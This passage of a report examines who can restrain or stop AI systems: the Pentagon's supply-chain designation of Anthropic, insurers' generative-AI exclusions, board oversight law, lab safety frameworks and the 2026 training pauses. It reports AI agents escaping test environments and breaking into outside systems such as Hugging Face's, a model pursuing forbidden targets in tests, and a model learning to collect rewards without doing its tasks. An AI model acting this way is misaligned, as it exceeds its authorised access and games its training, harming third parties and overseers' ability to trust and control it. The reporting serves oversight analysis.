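The majority has a point about inspection, since a customer that cannot look inside a model has to trust whoever trained it, and testing each new version only reduces the problem. But this is true of every AI supplier. Anthropic differed in that it had openly refused two uses, and a supplier planning sabotage would have more reason to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the majority's reasoning could reach well beyond AI, for instance to a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills.

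On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the court had not ruled on the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

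The Pentagon has been slower to stop using Claude than its statements suggested. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" or for the purposes Anthropic refuses to allow.

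The designation now also affects companies that had no part in the dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that contractors whose agreements include the relevant procurement clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. Whether this extends to using the products for a contractor's own office administration will depend on the case.

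## Insurers: exclusions, conditions and compulsory cover

An insurer limits an AI system by changing what it will pay for. The hotel's booking agent, for example, may refund up to €100 without staff approval. The hotel's insurer could refuse to cover the business at all, or exclude losses the agent causes. It could cover those losses up to a low cap, known as a sublimit, or charge more if the agent handles more bookings or larger refunds. It could also require regular tests of the agent and an employee's approval for any refund above €100.

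The hotel can reject all of these terms and run the agent at its own risk. If it accepts a condition and then breaks it, the insurer will probably find out only when the hotel makes a claim, and can then refuse to pay. An insurer's condition therefore restricts a system only as far as the operator fears having to cover a loss itself.

### When cover is compulsory

An operator that loses insurance required by a lender, a customer or the law has to replace it or stop using the system. California comes close to requiring insurance for driverless cars by making companies prove that they can pay for accidents.

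California Vehicle Code's *Section 38750* requires companies that offer driverless cars to the public to prove they can pay $5 million in damages, and the same sum applies to testing. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a company may not run its test cars on public roads unless this proof is in effect. Rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 kept the requirement, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech.

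But instead of buying insurance, the company can use a surety bond, in which another firm promises to pay if the company does not, or show that it can pay out of its own funds, which the DMV calls self-insurance. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the same three options for public service. By refusing cover, an insurer could therefore keep a start-up with little money off the road, but probably not Waymo, whose parent company is Alphabet.

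The $5 million that California requires is also small for a whole fleet. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its car dragged in 2023. An insurer that risks at most $5 million has limited reason to spend money checking how a fleet drives, so the rule does more to guarantee victims some compensation than to give insurers control.

### The new exclusions

Until recently, most companies had some insurance for AI losses without asking for it. A general liability policy, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property, usually did not mention AI, so an injury caused by a chatbot's advice might be covered like any other. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they had not priced it.

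Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published optional forms, dated January 2026, that let insurers exclude losses from generative AI. The table gives the three main forms, based on Verisk's descriptions in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

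| Form | Harm it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI | A claim the insurer could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A customer floods a kitchen by following AI-written installation instructions |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | A company's chatbot falsely accuses a competitor of fraud |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or finished work | A wall fails a year after a builder used AI to plan it |

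An insurer that uses the CG 40 48 exclusion still covers physical harm, but not claims like the one Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has brought against Google. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River is seeking more than $110 million because Google's AI-written search summary falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company.

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition clearly covers chatbots, but the courts would have to decide whether it covers software that scores job applicants.

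The words "arising out of" may matter more than the definition. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the exclusion may apply when AI was only one cause of a loss, or when a supplier used it. A contractor who used AI for a single estimate on an otherwise ordinary job might find a later claim excluded. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one that excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI, but adds that customers may be able to negotiate such clauses.

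Three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies. Berkley's proposal would exclude any claim tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims about products that merely contain it. Since AI is part of ordinary office software, a clause that broad could give the insurer an argument for denying almost any claim. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions and wanted the option to use them later.

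AIG's answer shows why the number of filings is a poor measure of how much cover companies have lost. An insurer files a form with a state and can add it to a customer's policy, usually at renewal, only after the filing takes effect. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force.

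Even the smaller number counts permissions to use an exclusion, not policies that contain one. An insurer that files in many states may appear many times, but the count leaves out insurers outside the state-licensed market, which can often change their wording without filing it. The number of affected policies could be much higher or lower than the filings suggest.

### Why a shared model worries insurers

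Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central. They are more worried about a fault in a widely used model that causes losses at thousands of companies at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each to a company that has a 1% chance of losing $1 million to a model failure in any year. The expected cost is $10,000 a policy, or $100 million in total. If the companies' losses are independent, about 100 will claim in a typical year, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims. The insurer will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million, so it can set a price and be fairly sure of covering its costs.

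Now suppose all 10,000 companies rely on the same model, and a single failure hits them all. The chance for each company is still 1%, and the expected cost is still $10,000 a policy. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. If it charged only the expected cost, it would need 100 years of premiums to cover one failure.

The insurer must therefore hold far more money, and investors expect a return on money they put at risk. The table assumes that they want 8% a year and that the insurer holds enough to pay its claims in all but about one year in a thousand.

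| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total paid in a bad year | About $135 million | $10 billion |
| Money needed beyond the $100 million expected cost | $35 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that money, per policy | $280 | $79,200 |
| Break-even premium | $10,280 | $89,200 |

A company that would pay $10,280 for $1 million of cover may well refuse to pay $89,200, so the insurer excludes the risk instead. The higher price is plausible. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reports from conversations with insurers that cover for catastrophes caused by the most advanced models might cost 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5%.

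The insurer could reduce the problem by spreading its policies across models. If 2,000 customers relied on each of five models that failed independently, a single failure would cost at most $2 billion, although at least one model would fail in about 5% of years. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that much of the risk comes from a few model providers. An insurer may also struggle to find out which model is in the software its customers buy.

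A $10 billion loss would not ruin the insurance industry. Trout puts the surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and the most cover a single company can buy at no more than $20 billion. The difficulty is persuading enough insurers to share a risk that none of them can yet measure.

An exclusion written for this reason is little evidence of whether a particular system is safe. Hospitals that check every AI recommendation lose their cover just as those that check none do, so the exclusion does not reward care. Insurers can reward care through prices and conditions, but only if they know something about the system.

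### Cyber policies and specialist cover

Cyber insurers have mostly avoided broad AI exclusions, even after agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems in 2026. The incidents caused no reported damage. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording, mainly to clarify how it applies to AI. QBE said its policy still covers losses when an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

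Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, and harm caused by a company's own AI agent may not involve one. A company might give an agent access to its network to repair weaknesses, and the agent might instead exploit a weakness and expose customers' data, with no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start. Some insurers may also decide that an agent's expensive mistake is not a cyber event if the agent worked as designed. Some executives said that parts of the industry were discussing narrower exclusions for such mistakes and for failures of a single model that affect many companies.

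Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures both companies that build models and those that use them. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched a policy for small and medium businesses in March 2026 that covers some of the losses the ISO forms exclude, such as water damage caused by a chatbot's installation guide. Armilla, a specialist, tests a customer's models for weaknesses before covering them and checks how the customer manages risk.

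Armilla will not insure anything related to medical diagnosis or applications focused on mental health, according to Newsmax. Mistakes in these areas can kill, and Perez's incident study found many cases of self-harm and bad medical advice involving chatbots. The provider of a mental health chatbot can still look for another insurer or go without cover, so Armilla's refusal does not take the chatbot off the market.

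The market for specialist AI insurance is still small. Deloitte projects that annual premiums could reach $4.8 billion by 2032, less than a third of current cyber insurance premiums. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk, says specialist policies are usually narrow and their limits can be low for the risk. For contractors, Trades Coverage found no standalone product from a state-licensed insurer that replaced the cover that exclusions had removed.

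### Do insurers make their customers safer?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can regulate safety, sometimes better than governments do. Economists have long worried that insurance instead makes people careless because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem they call moral hazard.

A condensed version of their article, published by the Cato Institute, argues that an insurer gains from every accident it prevents, because it bears the cost of covered accidents once a customer has paid its premium. It adds that insurers see claims from many customers, so they can work out which precautions cut losses by more than they cost. They can then offer discounts for those precautions and undercut their competitors.

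Insurers can also pay for precautions that no single customer would buy. A hidden tracker in one car also protects other cars, because thieves cannot tell which ones have it. The owner gets only part of that benefit, but an insurer that covers many cars gets more of it, and insurers often give a 20% discount for fitting a tracker. Insurers have also paid for crash tests and helped write fire codes. An insurer that covered hundreds of AI booking agents might similarly learn which refund limits prevent losses, which no single hotel could find out.

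Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, think this claim is exaggerated. Trout lists the kinds of failure that they and other sceptics point to. Insurers sometimes charge too little for a risk in order to win customers. Competition also gives them less reason to invest in safety, because a rival can offer a lower price to a customer they have helped make safer. And insurers can reduce their payouts without reducing harm, by helping customers tick boxes or hide information so that the customers are harder to sue.

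Cyber insurance is the closest test of these arguments, and its record is mixed. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard in many industries. This is evidence that insurers can change what companies do, but it doesn't show that the change reduced losses.

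In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that automatically tightened the security settings on their computers were almost six times less likely to have had an incident. Those with multi-factor authentication were about 1.4 times less likely to have had one, and only if they used it for all their sensitive data and remote logins. Companies that took these steps may also have been more careful in other ways, so the controls probably explain only part of the difference.

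Insurers' own results are harder to interpret. American cyber insurers paid out roughly 70% of their premiums in claims in 2020 and about 45% in 2022, after they had tightened their requirements. But they had also raised prices steeply, which would lower that share even if the requirements prevented no attacks. If an insurer doubled its prices and paid the same claims, the share would fall from 70% to 35%.

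Insurers also learn less from attacks than Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument assumes, because a hacked company often has its lawyers manage the investigation, and they may keep the technical findings confidential in case of a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, draw on cyber insurance to argue that making developers pay for harm may not be the best way to make AI safer.

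Even effective cyber controls might do little to prevent harm from AI. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents, mostly from April 2025 to March 2026, and found that standard cyber controls would have been no help in 329 and partial help in the other 28. A strong password, for example, does not stop a chatbot from inventing a legal citation. Kenneally's company stands to gain if insurers want new kinds of evidence, but the finding is plausible because most of these systems caused harm while running normally for authorised users.

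### Compulsory cover for the largest developers

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, argues that insurers could still get the developers of the most advanced models to operate more safely. Insurers could help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers have less reason to punish a developer for risks that fall on other people. But existing policies almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any one claim, so a catastrophe caused by AI would be largely uninsured.

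A badly designed insurance requirement would do little to make insurers limit AI use. If a law made many companies buy modest cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would compete for the business and exclude the worst risks. The largest developers would use captives, insurance companies that they own, which would have little reason to tell them to halt a system.

Trout instead proposes requiring only a few leading developers to each buy perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes. The law would ban captives that insure only their owner and require insurers to have strong credit ratings. One precedent is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its prices partly on what it finds. Even people who doubt that insurers make good regulators accept that specialist insurers like this one can reduce losses.

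A law meant to make developers safer by requiring insurance would halt them all, however safe, if nobody would sell the policy. Trout expects insurers to withdraw when the required cover is much above $500 million. To avoid this, the government could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry cover them jointly if they refuse.

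A mutual would have engineers who understand the models, and its members would have a reason to watch each other because every member would pay for another's disaster. But the developers would own the insurer that was supposed to restrain them, and they might all prefer lenient standards. Trout acknowledges that where courts judge a company's conduct by common industry practice, a single insurer for the whole industry may not want to raise the standard, because that could make its customers easier to sue.

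Insurers' influence also depends on liability law, which makes companies pay for harm they cause. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, argues that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If victims cannot successfully sue a developer, it has little to insure against, so the threat of losing cover matters little.

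### Losing cover without noticing, and carrying on without it

A company will not limit its AI system because of an exclusion it does not know about. Kenneally says many firms have lost, often without notice, protection they assumed their general or cyber policies gave them. Insurers usually add the exclusion at renewal, as an attachment to a long document. A large construction company may employ someone to read it, but a small contractor depends on its insurance broker.

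A company that knows its insurer won't cover an AI agent may still keep using it. Suppose the agent saves the business $500,000 a year and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is only $10,000, so the company would be foolish to switch the agent off just because it is uninsured. If the possible loss is $50 million, the expected loss rises to $500,000 and cancels out the saving, but a company with only $2 million can lose no more than that. Its victims would bear the rest, and the insurer's refusal would have left them worse off without making the agent any safer.

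An exclusion can also be hard to enforce. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that an insurer cannot rely on a clause excluding failures of someone else's model unless logs show what went wrong. Logs would also help an operator prove that its agent was not to blame. An insurer that requires them could settle claims faster and learn which failures are common. A yearly questionnaire is not enough to monitor an agent whose model may change several times between renewals.

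## Boards and safety committees inside the company

A company can stop its own AI system without a permit condition, a court order or a change in its insurance. It also usually sees a fault before outsiders do. Whether it acts in time depends on who inside the company has the authority to stop the system and how soon the evidence reaches them.

### From a staff report to a decision

Suppose a hotel chain runs a booking agent, and a receptionist notices that it is refunding guests who never asked for refunds. The receptionist tells a designated duty manager, who can pause the agent at once. A committee with people from operations, security and the legal department then reads the logs and decides whether the agent should resume as before, resume with a narrower scope, or stay off. If the fault is serious, or the committee and the chief executive disagree, the board decides.

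The duty manager should not wait for proof of a fault before pausing the system. If a pause costs the chain $20,000 an hour in lost bookings and prevents a fault that would cost $500,000 an hour, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 20,000/500,000, or 4%. Many justified pauses will therefore turn out to be false alarms, and staff will soon become unwilling to pause the system if the company punishes them for those.

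The same arithmetic is a reason not to let the sales director decide. If most of the harm falls on guests, and the person deciding gives that harm a tenth of its real weight, the threshold rises from 4% to 40%.

The power to approve a release is separate from the power to pause a running system. Delaying a launch costs money but doesn't disrupt people who already rely on the system, so a committee can take weeks and demand full evidence. Its members should not include anyone whose bonus depends on the launch. A pause may be needed at any hour and on partial evidence, so one trained person on duty should have the power to order it. Resuming should be harder than pausing, so the committee should make that decision rather than the person on duty.

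Waymo divided the work in roughly this way before its June recall, with one committee to restrict freeway driving at once and a Safety Board to decide later on the recall. OpenAI has since set a time limit for deciding whether to pause some of its internal work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, although the wording stops short of requiring a pause.

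Staff also need a way to report a problem when their own manager is the obstacle. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, employees can report suspected breaches anonymously and choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and an executive who does not report to that officer. A report about the officer can go to a board member. The board gets a summary every quarter and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

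### What the law expects of directors

American shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The main rule comes from a 1996 case in Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million for illegally paying doctors who referred patients to it. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about serious problems, but that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable.

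Under the test Delaware's Supreme Court later set out, shareholders must show either that the directors made no real effort to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored it. In both cases the directors must have known they were failing in their duty. Carelessness is not enough, and a disaster does not prove bad faith.

For years, courts dismissed almost all shareholder claims of poor board oversight at an early stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, its board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report bad test results. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the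 case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

Boeing's shareholders relied on the Blue Bell decision after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed their claim to go ahead. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and after the first crash, in October 2018, it put off its own investigation and left the plane in service. The second crash came in March 2019. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise. Blue Bell's case also settled, for $60 million, so neither court decided whether the directors were liable. The money in such cases goes to the company because the claim belongs to it, and the victims have to sue separately.

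A board whose company sells driverless rides or a general-purpose AI model would struggle to argue that safety is a side issue. It should have a safety committee, a fixed place for safety on its agenda and a rule about which incidents managers must report. The board of a bank with one customer-service chatbot has a better case for leaving the matter to managers.

The duty does much less to make a board stop anything. Delaware courts distinguish ignoring breaches of the law from taking a business risk that goes badly. In 2009, a Delaware court dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over mortgage losses. Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to detailed safety regulation, but AI developers in the United States have few binding safety rules to break. A board that hears a warning, discusses it and votes to carry on will therefore probably escape liability, even if its decision was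 wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors legal protection if they order an expensive pause, but outsiders cannot force one because only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

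Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders then accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the change in court, let it proceed on conditions. The committee belongs to the foundation, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a director of the company. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would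 allow. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

These conditions have two weak points. First, all the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, so they were largely overseeing themselves. Second, the committee's explicit power is to halt a release. It could argue that it may also require the company to withdraw a model already in use as a safety measure, but it would be making that argument during an emergency.

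Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by appointing board members. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic designed the trust to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not normally approve models. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the trust. They need approval from both only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models make the extra risk small. Requiring a second opinion there is sensible, because a company that wants to release a model can always make that argument. In April 2026,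 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI's committee could block a particular release directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees would usually have to persuade the directors or replace them. However, the trustees have less financial interest in their company, and by choosing directors they can influence decisions other than releases. Neither company publicly names anyone outside management who can switch off a model in use.

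### Whether the laboratories' frameworks cover a running model

Perez finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include no provisions for a model already running. Google DeepMind responds to an unacceptable risk by withholding deployment. OpenAI commits to halting further development when a model reaches its "Critical" level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Microsoft's more general 2022 standard comes closer to covering this case, since it requires developers to describe how they would undo an update or turn off a feature, and how long the change would take to reach every user.

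Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers every model it offers the public and explains whether it will continue to deploy them. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing deployment to improve safety. The policy therefore allows for a stop and makes managers reconsider models in use, but it sets no trigger, deadline or procedure for stopping one. Reports published months apart are also of little use in an emergency.

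Perez's survey also leaves out some of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI (2026) describes a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers incident response and was written to meet Californian and European law. The 30-minute rule applies to running models, but only in internal work. For customers, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that monitors would automatically stop a task that appeared to exceed its authority. ChatGPT users might then be able to review the action and continue.

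Stopping one task is much easier than withdrawing the model behind millions of them. The laboratories are technically able to withdraw a model, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June, on 90 minutes' notice according to a news report that Perez cites. The gap is in the rules for withdrawing one on the company's own judgement.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic promised in its first safety policy, published in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped the promise in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose influence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Firstpost.

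The argument has force when rivals really would fill the gap, but a company can use it to justify almost any release. Without the promise, a pause also depends on people who would lose money from it. Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused work several times that year.

OpenAI's pauses began after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It first suspended research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use internet tools, then let the runs resume one by one. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release.

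OpenAI also became concerned about Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. On 6 August it concluded from tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, meaning that the model might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model over cyber risk.

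The pause was partial from the start. Work on Astra that met the new rules continued, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that the company was working to make the model generally available (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, thought OpenAI should have paused Astra sooner after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, and released it two days later.

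The pause lasted only four weeks, but it led to changes. OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran those tests itself, and it mentions no decision by the Safety and Security Committee in its three August and September accounts of the pause. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee could have held Astra back for longer, or wanted to.

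On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed two delays that it had not announced at the time. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which was learning to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it barred changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks a model practises on) for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those in use.

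After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic also paused cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Some were still paused at the end of August. Neither laboratory was stopping altogether, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors, who want new models quickly. Anthropic had gone public that month.

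All of these pauses held back models or work inside the laboratories, not products that customers were already paying for. Stopping at that stage costs a company less than withdrawing a product, and it prevents some harm that a later withdrawal could not. These pauses are weak evidence of whether either company would withdraw a popular model that was already earning money.

### Uber and Cruise

Two driverless-car companies stopped systems that were on public roads. Uber suspended all its self-driving tests in March 2018, the day after the fatal crash in Tempe. Nobody had ordered it to, though Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing in the state a week later. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December.

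Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed senior colleagues to warn that its cars were being damaged nearly every other day. He wanted fewer cars on the road and two people in each one. Federal investigators later found that the unit had no safety division and no safety manager, so no one obviously had both the job of assessing his warning and the power to act on it.

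In December 2024 General Motors, which owned about 90% of Cruise, announced that it would no longer fund Cruise's robotaxis. It cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. General Motors had already spent more than $10 billion, and expected the decision to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise had paused its driverless cars nationwide in October 2023, two days after California suspended its permits, but by 2024 it was testing again in other states with people behind the wheel.

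Cruise lost its permits, its chief executive and a year of progress because of the accident, which helped make the business look hopeless. Still, General Motors did not say the cars were too dangerous, and a company with better prospects might have paid for the repairs.

| Case | What stopped | What continued | Main reason given | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | All road tests of self-driving cars | Ordinary Uber rides | Safety, after a death | Nine months |
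| General Motors, December 2024 | Money for Cruise's robotaxis | Work on driver assistance | Cost and competition | For good |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training, and part of the work on Astra | Models already on sale | Safety, after a break-in and new test results | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Cyber tests and riskier training environments | Models already on sale | Safety, after break-ins | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
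| Anthropic, November 2026 | First stage of training the next model | Models already on sale | Safety, as a precaution | At least six weeks |

A company that stops an AI system for safety reasons can say what needs fixing, and it restarts the system once that is fixed. If money drives the decision, the company may close a safe system or keep a dangerous one running because it is profitable. Outsiders can check the stated reason by asking whether the company named a fault and kept paying people to repair it.

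### Late information and a reversed decision

Directors depend on managers for most of what they know. Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board in 2022, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Managers can also be unaware of problems. OpenAI traced the July break-in to its own agents four days after Hugging Face stopped it. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms.

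Even a well-informed board may be unable to enforce its decisions. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the business, so investors had no vote. But within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many held shares they expected to sell in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

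OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but left every product running. A law firm that OpenAI hired concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, led to the removal. The episode is still the best evidence of what a laboratory's board would face if it stopped a profitable model against the wishes of staff and investors, since both could make the same threats they made then.

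The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. Employees had no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. Staff have less reason to revolt when a board delays one release and publishes the test result that led to the delay. A board should also decide beforehand who will run the company if senior people leave.

### A veto for researchers

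If managers gain from releasing a system and boards hear of problems late, the people who build it might be given a veto. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues for such a veto over military uses of AI. Researchers and affected communities could block the transfer or deployment of a system, but not research or publication. They would need grounds set in advance, such as a credible risk of military use, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups or a breach of international law. A group would make the decision, the other side could appeal, and rules would protect objectors from retaliation. The veto would need no new treaty, because universities could write it into contracts and funders could make it a condition of grants.

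The case for giving ethics reviewers the power to stop an AI system rests on three ways in which review fails without it. Responsibility is spread over so many people that nobody has to act. Institutions that hold back lose money to those that don't. And a review can produce paperwork without changing the decision.

In the paper's simple model, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is $\alpha^{n-1}/n$, where $n$ is the number of people or bodies in the chain and $\alpha$ is the chance that each coordinates with the rest. With the paper's defaults of six actors and $\alpha = 0.95$, that share is about 13%. In the model, competition also reduces voluntary restraint to 15% of its maximum. The model multiplies these two figures, so even a perfectly documented review prevents only about 2% of the harm.

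When the model includes a veto, it sets enforcement at 100% and restraint at whatever level the veto imposes. It therefore builds in the improvement and cannot show that a real veto would work. The paper's precedents are more useful. An American ethics board for medical research can refuse a study or suspend one already under way. A company needs to keep these two powers separate. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a weaker precedent because it inspects nuclear sites but cannot itself stop a state from building a weapon.

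One objection is that another supplier may take the work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, under which the company helped the Pentagon to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The employees had ended their own company's involvement, which mattered to them, but other contractors, reportedly including Palantir, continued the project and the military still got its software.

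The legitimacy of a researchers' veto is harder to settle. Researchers know how a system fails, but nobody elected them, and they may disagree about which wars or surveillance are justified. Pentagon officials already object to a supplier having a say over lawful military uses, and they would object more strongly to a committee of its employees having one. Sahoo and colleagues want people from affected communities to hold binding votes. This would include people who bear the harm, but it does not settle who may speak for them. Sahoo and colleagues also concede that hostile actors could capture a veto body, and that a veto would not change who pays for research.

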